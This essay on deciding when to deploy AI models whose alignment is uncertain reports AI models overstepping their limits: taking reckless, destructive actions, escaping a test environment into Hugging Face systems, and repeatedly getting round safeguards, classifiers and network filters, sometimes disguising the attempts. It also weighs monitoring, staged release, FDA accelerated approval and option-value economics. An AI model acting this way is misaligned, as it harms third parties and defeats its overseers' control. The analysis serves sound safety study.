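Anthropic still thinks the risk was manageable and the early use very valuable. If so, even perfect evidence on 23 February would not have stopped the deployment, but it might have changed the terms. Because the model seemed so reliable, staff often gave it more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. So the evidence would have been most useful for deciding how much access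 to give the model, and a yes-or-no check was not much help with that.

Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response, but this could not undo the public postings. The final version has not shown the same severe misbehaviour, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Anthropic held the model back from general release, mainly because of its hacking ability, and urged the partners who received it not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

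Anthropic also promised to repeat the check on later models, with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside the tools that staff use. It is unclear whether it has done so. Unlike the system card for Mythos Preview, those for Mythos 5, from June, and Opus 5, from July, have no separate section on such a check, but that doesn't show that Anthropic dropped it.

Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both cover monitored use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activity showed it recognised them as transgressions. Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored completions, which Anthropic calls comparable to Mythos 5. The upper limit for Mythos Preview was also 1 in 10,000, so these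 figures give no sign that later models have stopped making such attempts.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's tests for its long-running model came from a time when models ran shorter jobs, as the first section described. Around May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Such work requires persistence, and the model's persistence also caused trouble during limited use by staff.

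OpenAI found that this model often kept looking for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. In one case it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and when a safeguard blocked the attempt, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that judged one action at a time could miss their combined effect. The model was open with the user about its intentions, however, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around the safeguard.

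While access was paused, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, which likely contributed to the problem. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The company also built a monitor that can halt a session and ask the user to look at it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay is better evidence about familiar failures than about new ones. The misses may also have been minor partly by luck. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. Several weeks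 of renewed use, in which OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards, are probably better evidence.

None of this could take back the technique that the model had published on GitHub.

### OpenAI's summer and autumn of 2026

By 20 July, when OpenAI published that account, another of its models had already escaped from a research environment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes the escape, drawing on OpenAI's documents. During an internal test of hacking ability, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal service that the model had been misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security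 incident the next day.

OpenAI had decided only to test this model, not to release it or even let staff work with it. The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and monitored some but not all other runs in which a model could use tools. The decision that mattered, to run the test, therefore came at a stage that OpenAI was not monitoring closely.

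OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew. It halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each kind of work separately. On 7 August, after concluding that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The two-week training pause covered models meant for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment. It reports that the new security standards came at great cost and delayed its research.

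With Astra, OpenAI gave weight to preliminary evidence, which it had not done with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests supported that evidence and led the company to conclude that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. By then, OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the protections.

The August work did not close every gap. On 20 September an agent in training, trying to answer a research question, found a fault in the network filtering and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Yet OpenAI had set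 a rule in August that, for a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment training. The company had still found the problem early enough to limit the disruption, since it lost time and computing power but no customers depended on the model.

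During the same weeks, early evidence did hold up a release. On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Staff had seen the same combination in the long-running model a few months earlier, and although that lesson came too late for that model, it may have helped OpenAI to judge Astra before release.

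In November OpenAI said a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or cancel the release. The company isolates models during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI sees the move to staff use as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying past coding sessions. Before release, it runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use.

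The review before staff use is the most worrying because it relies on tests much like those in Anthropic's 24-hour check. That check also included a replay of real coding requests and still missed the worst behaviour.

### Why the known failures look so reversible

In each of these cases, somebody noticed the problem, the company stopped or repaired the model, and the public eventually heard about it. A failure that nobody notices never becomes a case study, and a company has less reason to publicise one it could not fix. The published record can therefore make failures look much easier to reverse than they are.

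Suppose that 100 deployments go seriously wrong. Developers notice 50 of them and reverse 40 of those. They publish reports on 30 of the 40 they reversed, but on only 2 of the 10 they could not. Even if every report is honest, readers see 32 failures, of which 94% were reversed, although the true share is 40%.

How often developers fail to notice is unknown, but the accounts contain some clues. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all its tool-using runs. None of the attempts to bypass restrictions that Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview were subtle, and its monitoring would have been less likely to detect subtle ones. OpenAI's long-running model wrote down what it was doing, but more advanced models may leave fewer such traces. While at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor through their written reasoning than earlier models.

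News of a failure can also come late. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. A count of OpenAI's incidents made in July would have missed it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when TechSpot wrote, and the department found no evidence of damage.

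OpenAI has taken steps to make the record more complete. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose publishing an incident, an internal advisory group settles disagreements, and the company searches for incidents without waiting for staff to report them. It investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. But it publishes them only where it considers this possible and appropriate, and outsiders can't easily check what it leaves out. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a phrase that doesn't specify how serious the misalignment was.

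Altman had also said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. People inside the company may also be getting more cautious. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies after it had dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as openly as before. The three are in a dispute with their former employer, but their account matters here because two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the public record depends on that kind of work.

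Selection also makes early deployment look worse than it is, because nobody writes a post-mortem when a company goes ahead on weak evidence and nothing happens. For the same reason, we can't use these cases to estimate how often tests before deployment catch problems. Nearly all of them are on record because the tests missed something. We would also need to count the models that tests held back, like GPT-6.1 Astra, and developers presumably retrain many of those without telling anyone.

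### Drug approval, where somebody kept count

Medicine has a much fuller record of decisions made on early evidence. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious illnesses. The manufacturer can sell the drug once it shows an effect on a surrogate measure, such as the shrinking of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a longer life. It then has to run further trials to confirm the benefit. Because the FDA's approvals are public, researchers can follow every drug approved this way, including those that got little attention afterwards.

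*A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval of Malignant Hematology and Oncology Drugs and Biologics* (Beaver and colleagues, 2018) followed 93 approved uses of cancer drugs. *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) examined what the later trials had measured for the same 93 uses. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at a more recent group of 46 approvals with over five years of follow-up.

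| Study | Approvals | What counts as confirmation | Confirmed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver and colleagues | 93, from 1992 to 2017 | The FDA accepted the later evidence | 55% | 5% |
| Gyawali and colleagues | The same 93 | A trial showed longer survival | 20% | not applicable |
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | The FDA granted regular approval | 63% | 22% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 46 | A trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 43% | 22% |

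The share of approvals confirmed depends heavily on what counts as confirmation. Gyawali and colleagues found that in another 20% of cases the later trial showed an improvement only on the surrogate used for the original approval, and in 21% only on a different surrogate. A second trial showing that a drug shrinks tumours doesn't establish that patients live longer. AI developers can run into the same problem if they try to confirm a model's alignment after release with more of the tests it passed before.

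Confirmation was also slow, and companies that are already selling a drug have little reason to hurry it. The median time to confirmation was 3.4 years in the study by Beaver and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found that the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period they studied, but 7 of their 46 approvals were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval, and 35 of those had at least one trial running late.

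Even clear evidence against a product can take years to act on. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found that it did not reduce premature births or improve the health of newborns. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in about five days, partly because no outside company had a right to contest the decision.

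If a drug has a 63% chance of working, a regulator's early approval has positive expected value as long as the loss from a drug that doesn't work is less than 1.7 times the gain from one that does. At 43%, the loss has to be below about three-quarters of the gain. Those may be reasonable figures for a dying patient with no other treatment, but in the earlier AI examples the loss was twenty times the gain. With a loss that large, a developer whose method had a 63% chance of working would need to be able to avert about 91% of the loss before deploying, or about 96% if the chance were 43%.

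Cancer drugs and AI models also differ in who is exposed to the risk. A patient who takes an unproven cancer drug usually knows it is unproven, and takes on most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A bad drug also harms each patient more or less independently, and the exposure ends when the patient stops taking it, while a model's actions can spread through other systems or shape its successor.

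In other ways the AI developer is better placed. It can see within hours what a model did and can often replace it in a day. It needs to be quick, because a model may be obsolete long before 3.4 years are up. But speed only helps with failures the developer notices, and monitoring mostly finds incidents that look wrong individually. A drug trial has a control group and an outcome chosen in advance, so it can find that 30% of patients died instead of the expected 25%, even if no single death looks suspicious.

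The FDA's long experience led Congress to change the rules at the end of 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. The equivalent for a new AI model would be to start the follow-up study before release, alongside the response plan that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

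## When is it better to wait, and when does only acting bring the evidence?

A developer with weak evidence can also hold the model back until better evidence arrives. Whether that helps depends on where the evidence comes from. Some evidence arrives whatever the developer does with the new model (learning by waiting), because researchers build better tests and find faults in other models that the new one may share. Other evidence comes only from training, deploying or scaling up the technology (learning by doing), so a developer that simply waits will never get it.

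### A good bet that is worth postponing

Environmental economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wild land when nobody is sure what it would be worth untouched. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Built-up land can't be turned back into wilderness, so if people will know more in a few years, preserving the land for now lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to build. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this advantage, so a positive expected value is not enough reason to build today.

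Economists call the advantage of waiting *quasi-option value*, or more loosely option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is zero if the commitment is fully reversible or the delay brings no information.

With the base numbers and a prior of 0.97, deploying today has an expected value of 0.37. Suppose that waiting will bring perfect evidence but lose a share c of the benefit, because customers go without the model and the model ages. The developer will then deploy only if the alignment method worked, so waiting has an expected value of 0.97 × (1 − c), which is more than 0.37 whenever c is below 62%. The developer should therefore wait even if the delay loses half the benefit of an aligned model, although deploying today has a clearly positive expected value.

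That comparison overstates the case for waiting, because the developer can test the model before deploying. Deploying only if the model passes the 0.5/0.1 test is worth 0.573, and waiting beats this only if c is below 41%. If the developer can also avert half the loss after release, the limit drops to 25%. The limit also depends on what the developer learns by waiting. If waiting provides only the result of the 0.5/0.1 test, and the alternative is to deploy at once without any test, c has to be below 23% for waiting to be better.

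Often nobody knows when the evidence will arrive. Suppose each month of delay loses 1% of the benefit. Waiting one more month is then better than deploying now if the chance that perfect evidence arrives during that month is above about 1.6%. Asking how likely the evidence is to arrive in the next month seems more useful for a developer than asking whether to "wait for the evidence", because somebody has to name the evidence and estimate when it will come.

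The acceptable delay shrinks quickly as confidence rises. For perfect evidence, the limit on c is (1 − p)L/(pB), which is 20% at a prior of 0.99 and 2% at 0.999. There is no limit below the deployment threshold, because the developer would not deploy today anyway and so gives up nothing by waiting.

Economists also use "option value" for a different quantity, from the finance literature. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, while the finance version is the net value of waiting. If the delay loses 20% of the benefit, the quasi-option value is 0.60, and waiting is worth 0.41 more than deploying immediately. If it loses 70%, the quasi-option value is still 0.29, but waiting is worth 0.08 less than deploying. A positive quasi-option value is therefore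 not enough to show that the developer should delay.

### When waiting teaches nothing

If the evidence comes only from use, waiting loses part of the benefit without changing the prior. The developer should then either deploy the model or drop it, unless it can learn from a small deployment. *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (Miller and Lad, 1984) gives a Bayesian treatment of the environmental version of this problem. For AI, the calculation for a small trial follows from the formulas for late evidence.

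Suppose that a developer starts with a share s of the full deployment. If the model is misaligned, the trial exposes it with probability d, and the developer withdraws it. If nothing turns up, the developer deploys fully. Assume for now that harm grows in proportion to use, that the trial raises no false alarms, and that it takes no time. The plan is then worth

pB − (1 − p)L × [ s + (1 − s)(1 − d) ].

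The square brackets contain the part of the loss that still happens, so the trial acts like a recoverable share of (1 − s)d. The table gives results for a trial 5% the size of the full deployment.

| Chance that the trial exposes a misaligned model | Worth at a prior of 0.97 | Worth at 0.93 | Lowest prior at which to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | −0.47 | 0.952 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.913 |
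| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.500 |

A developer that thinks its method is only slightly more likely to work than not could therefore be right to start a small, conclusive trial, though it would need a prior of 0.952 to release the model to everyone without a trial. When deployment itself produces evidence, taking that learning into account can justify more deployment than ignoring it would, which is the opposite of Arrow and Fisher's advice.

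The case for a trial depends mostly on the assumption that harm grows with use. A model that escapes from one customer's system may do as much damage as one that a million customers use. If a 5% trial exposes the world to the whole loss, the developer gains nothing by starting small, and the threshold goes back to 0.952.

### Does the prospect of learning always call for caution?

If a choice is yes-or-no and nobody can reverse it, the prospect of more evidence favors waiting, as long as the evidence will arrive either way. Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that if holding back is best when little evidence is coming, it is also best when more is coming. Only someone who held back can use the extra evidence. But when people can choose how far to go, whether the prospect of more evidence favors holding back depends on what they value.

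In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. The planner can pave more in the next period but can't restore a farm. The more the planner expects to learn before then, the less land it should pave now.

In another example, the effect can go the other way. Somebody spreads their wealth over three periods and will learn something about investment returns before choosing how much to invest in the second. Spending is the irreversible act, because the money is gone. Better information is a reason to save more now, to have more to invest if the prospects turn out well. But it also lets the saver expect a better future, which is a reason to spend more today. Which reason is stronger depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as a person gets richer. If it is 1, doubling somebody's spending halves the worth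 of another dollar to them. In Epstein's model, better information raises saving when relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers it above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1.

In general, the value of keeping a little more in reserve depends on what the decision-maker will believe later. Better evidence spreads those possible beliefs further apart, in both the optimistic and pessimistic directions. The decision-maker should be more cautious now if this spread raises the average value of the extra reserve, and less cautious if it lowers it. For some problems it can do either, depending on the evidence.

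Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this to a product that may prove toxic and whose damage builds up with use, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. They asked when the prospect of better science justifies using less of the product today. Their answer depends on *prudence*, which measures how strongly a risky future makes somebody save. If the damage can take only two values, the prospect of better science justifies using less now exactly when prudence is at least twice risk aversion. For the usual family of utility functions, this again means a relative risk aversion of at most 1.

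In their simulations, the prospect of better information can lower or raise today's consumption. The damage is equally likely to be high or low, and a later signal will move the odds to as much as 70 to 30. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of the strongest signal cuts today's consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot later shrink the accumulated stock faster than it decays. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and no such restriction, the same prospect raises today's consumption. When the restriction is added in this second case, slightly better information lowers consumption at some points and raises it at others.

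Economists still disagree about how common the exceptions are. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than most economists recognise, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Measurement doesn't settle the disagreement, because the estimates of relative risk aversion that Gollier and colleagues cite range from 0.1 to 100.

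Publishing a model's weights is close to Epstein's yes-or-no choice, so expecting better evidence next year is a reason to wait. Letting a new model write a company's code is more like the toxic product, because exposure builds up and the company can adjust the amount every week. A company that expects much better auditing tools next year might reasonably let the model write more code now, because it expects to be able to find the bad parts later. Or it might let the model write less, so that it has less to throw away if an audit finds serious problems. Economic theory doesn't favour either choice without more information about the company's attitude to risk. The base numbers include no risk aversion, so under them the prospect of evidence that will arrive whether or not the company acts can only favour waiting.

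### Two models of adoption that give opposite advice

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI as a whole. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that may have disastrous uses. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may never happen, but if one does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

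Society learns just by living through years without a disaster. In the main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. It is complete after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

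Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. It does more damage, and when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts the future, most of the value lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little of it. At Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate of 4%, a yearly damage that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71, compared with 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on damage that never ends and on growth and discount rates that happen to be close. When damages are small compared with the technology's output, faster growth instead calls for faster adoption.

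Part of the delay occurs because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so for years there is little to gain by switching. If it started out 50% better, the same formula would cut the time to full adoption from about 43 years to about 29 at the slower growth rate, but would hardly change it at the faster one.

For alignment, the weakest assumption is that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman argue in its defence that people can often recognise misuse gradually, without widespread adoption, but they concede that society might learn about the dangers or about safe use from early adoption. Their defence is plausible for misuse such as disinformation but much weaker for the alignment of a particular model, because a model that nobody runs can't have an incident, so the absence of incidents isn't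 evidence about its alignment.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite. In its model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share adopted in that period, so 10% adoption gives a 10% chance of discovering the harm and full adoption guarantees it.

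If society can reverse its adoption, it should adopt fully at once or not at all. With the base numbers and two periods that count equally, it should adopt fully at any prior above 0.909, down from 0.952 without learning. The threshold is the same for a developer that can recover half the loss, because what society learns in the first period lets it avoid the loss in the second, which is half the total.

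If society must keep whatever it has adopted, it should be more careful. At a prior of 0.97, it should adopt 81% in the first period, when without learning it would have adopted everything. At 0.95, just below the old threshold, it should adopt a little under half, when without learning it would have adopted nothing. Below about 0.943, the experiment isn't worth its risk. (These figures come directly from the model's payoffs, because two of the formulas in the 2024 manuscript appear to contain slips.)

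Gans compares first-period adoption in a society that expects to learn with adoption in one that expects to learn nothing. An optimist is someone who would have adopted even without learning.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By adopting | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

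The two papers disagree mostly about where evidence comes from. Gans expects laboratories to do well where they can reproduce the conditions of real use, as they do with drugs and building materials, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a laboratory test might block a generative AI tool that at first makes students harder to assess and less motivated but later gives them better personal teaching. It might also pass a new social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test but changes people's behaviour in harmful ways over several years.

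Gans's weakest assumption is that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption. This makes small trials nearly useless, because a release to 5% of users would miss the harm 95% of the time. That may be about right for effects on a whole society, but it is far too pessimistic for faults that appear in single tasks, because even a small release of a popular model produces a lot of data. Gans also assumes that full adoption always exposes harm by the end of the first period, but an AI system that hides its misbehaviour might not be caught by then.

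### A cap that moves with the evidence

Real developers learn by acting and by waiting at the same time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both together. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good, so that more of it is better for society, or bad, so that more is worse. Information about which it is arrives as the technology scales up and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets a larger share of the gains or bears less of the harm.

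Under these assumptions, the regulator's best policy is to work out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It then forbids the firm to go beyond that path and otherwise leaves it alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, because the cap moves as evidence comes in. For instance, a regulator might allow a release to 1% of users in the first month and 10% in the second, but freeze it at 1% if something worrying turned up.

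They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the firm may know or want within the model's assumptions. The regulator need not worry about a firm that stays below the cap, because such a firm has either seen bad news or wants to keep the chance to stop later. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, so any caution that makes sense for the firm also makes sense for society. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is also the only one among policies with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway.

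The assumption that nobody can scale back down fits published weights but not most AI products. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Where a developer can reverse most of the harm, the right cap is higher, perhaps so high that it hardly matters. To calculate its own ideal path, the regulator also needs a prior, a ratio of losses to gains and some idea of how fast each kind of learning works. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. Their model also leaves out competition, since it has only one firm.

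It also has an extension in which safety research or new institutions can turn a bad technology into a good one, though this gets harder as the technology grows. Such repairs can justify waiting even when waiting brings no evidence. With the base numbers, suppose that a delay lets researchers repair half of all misaligned models without showing which ones needed it. The prior probability of alignment rises from 0.97 to 0.985, and the developer should accept the delay if it loses less than 32% of the benefit.

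In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments had been premature. They wrote that stronger systems had not done significant harm and that scaling had taught people a great deal. A month later, one of OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face. Their point about learning by doing is fair, but the lack of harm until then is only moderate evidence that the risk was small, because a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster turns out well nine times in ten.

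### What a limited release can reveal

Staged deployment is the practical compromise between waiting and acting. The developer releases a model to a few users, monitors it, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. How much this helps depends on the kind of failure.

The first section's example was a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, in a model that would handle a million tasks a day at full release. A good chance of seeing this failure requires 300,000 tasks, which would take about seven hours at full release or 30 days with a release to 1% of users. In both cases, the expected number of failures is three. If somebody noticed each failure at once and could stop the model immediately, starting small would delay the discovery without preventing any harm.

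Starting with a small release limits the failures that occur while the developer reacts. If the developer needs five days to notice a failure and withdraw the model, a full release produces 50 more failures in that time, and a 1% release produces half a failure on average. So the slower a developer is to notice and respond, the more it gains by starting small. It gains the most when harm stays hidden for months, provided that the first stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear. A week of limited use followed by full release gives almost no protection against such harm.

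Other failures appear only at scale. Redwood Research worries, for example, about goals that spread between copies of a model. Suppose that at full scale each affected copy would affect two others on average, and that this number is proportional to the size of the deployment. At 5% of full scale the number is 0.1, so one original case leads to an average of 1.1 cases in total, which looks harmless. At 50% it reaches 1, and the spread can continue until somebody stops it. A developer that goes straight from 5% to full scale gets no warning. One that doubles the release each time would see the average outbreak grow from 1.1 cases to 1.25, then 1.7, then 5 at 40%, and could stop there. To get that warning, somebody has to measure the outbreaks, and the size of each later step matters as much as the size of the first.

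Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also allows for evidence that appears only with both scale and time. A year with a few users and a week with all of them may together still miss what a year with all of them would reveal. For example, customers gradually build an AI model into things that no early user thought of. The recoverable share may therefore shrink from one stage to the next, so a developer should estimate it again before each one.

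Adding a stage helps only if it can catch misalignment that earlier stages miss. Suppose a model goes to 5% of full use, then 30%, then everyone, and each limited stage exposes half of the misaligned models that reach it. About 65% of the loss is then avoidable, and the developer can start at a prior of 0.875. With the 5% stage alone, 47.5% of the loss is avoidable, and the developer needs a prior of 0.913. But if the 30% stage can expose only the kinds of misalignment that the 5% stage would already have exposed, it just adds delay.

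The evidence from an early stage also depends on who takes part. Trusted partners tend to be careful and to have their own security staff, which limits harm but also means they do fewer of the foolish things the public will do later. The evidence depends even more on what the developer measures, as OpenAI found with its trial of the GPT-4o update.

Staged release has one clear advantage over tests: the work is real, so there are no artificial scenarios for a misaligned model to notice. But the model may still be able to tell that only a few people are using it, that they are watching closely, or that it has little access. It could then behave well until it has the access it wants, as in Chen and colleagues' model. A developer can limit this problem by never giving the model an opportunity much greater than those it has already had.

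### Uses narrow enough to begin with

A developer can restrict what a model does as well as how many people use it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains why restricting a model's tasks can justify using it even when its alignment is too uncertain for general use. The paper treats relying on an AI as delegation, in which a person hands over decisions to an agent that may know more and have different goals.

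A person would be willing to hand over *any* decision to an AI only if, once she learned what it believes and wants, she would agree with its preferences between any two acts. Almost any misalignment breaks this condition, because the difference would matter in at least one possible decision.

For a limited set of decisions, the condition can be far weaker. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a person who has to bet on whether it will rain, at odds she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is as likely as not. An AI will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she is sure it is underconfident. If it puts the chance at 60%, it will certainly rain, and if it puts it at 40%, it certainly won't. Whatever the odds are, she should let the AI choose, because it will never choose worse than she would have on her own. Yet she would still disagree with some of its choices if she knew its forecast. Suppose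 a bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. An AI that puts the chance at 60% would decline the bet, but she would accept it if she knew that forecast.

The same reasoning applies to the base numbers. A model with a prior of 0.80 is well below the threshold of 0.952 for general release. Suppose a company uses it only to draft letters that a person checks. This brings a fifth of the full benefit, and a misaligned model would do only twice as much harm there as an aligned one would do good. The threshold for this use is two-thirds, and its expected value is 0.08. The company can begin this use now because its current confidence in the model is already above the threshold.

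Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI's *reach*, meaning the options open to it, changes which decisions come up. An AI with wide reach may find opportunities that a person would have missed, and these can outweigh some misalignment. It may also have options that nobody wants it to have, such as skilled manipulation, or end up in high-stakes negotiations that its user would never have entered. So if the company permits a model to draft letters, but the model can also send them and read everyone's files, the company has in practice approved a much wider use.

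A narrow use can be worthwhile and still teach the company little about general release. With a prior of 0.80, a clean record justifies general release only if the narrow use would expose at least 80% of misaligned models. Letter-writing surely wouldn't, since it gives a misaligned model almost no reason to misbehave. The company would learn more from a use that gave such a model more reason to misbehave, but it would also have more to lose. Herrmann and colleagues note that people can learn by trial and error when to delegate, but that this works less well as the stakes rise.

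## At which stage does a pause buy the most evidence?

A developer that decides to pause can do so before it trains a model, after training but before its staff use the model, or after a period of staff use but before public release. A later pause gives the developer more to examine. But by then the model may already have done some of the harm, or set it in motion, and evidence can't help with that harm.

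Suppose the loss of 20 from a misaligned model has three parts. The first 2 becomes possible as soon as the weights exist, because somebody could steal them or the model could escape. Another 12 comes from internal use, mostly through the model's work on its successors, and the remaining 6 comes from public release. Suppose also that evidence improves from stage to stage. If we ignore false alarms and the cost of delay, then at a prior of 0.97 each pause is worth 0.03 × the chance of exposing a misaligned model × the loss still avoidable.

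| When the developer pauses | Chance of exposing a misaligned model | Loss still avoidable | Worth of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 20 | 0.12 |
| After training, before internal use | 0.5 | 18 | 0.27 |
| Before public release | 0.8 | 6 | 0.14 |

The middle pause is worth the most, but only because of how the loss is divided in this invented example. If public release accounted for 16 of the 20, the last pause would be worth the most, at 0.38. If 14 came with the weights, pausing before training would be best. The best stage to pause therefore depends on how fast evidence improves and how much of the danger comes at each stage.

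### Bostrom's case for pausing once the system exists

Bostrom focuses on the speed of progress. Phase 1 lasts until somebody could deploy the decisive system, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence) but doesn't define exactly. Phase 2 is any deliberate delay after that, and he divides it into four periods. During Phase 1, safety researchers have only weaker systems to work on and don't know the design of the one that matters. Once it exists, they can run it in confinement, probe it, alter it and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

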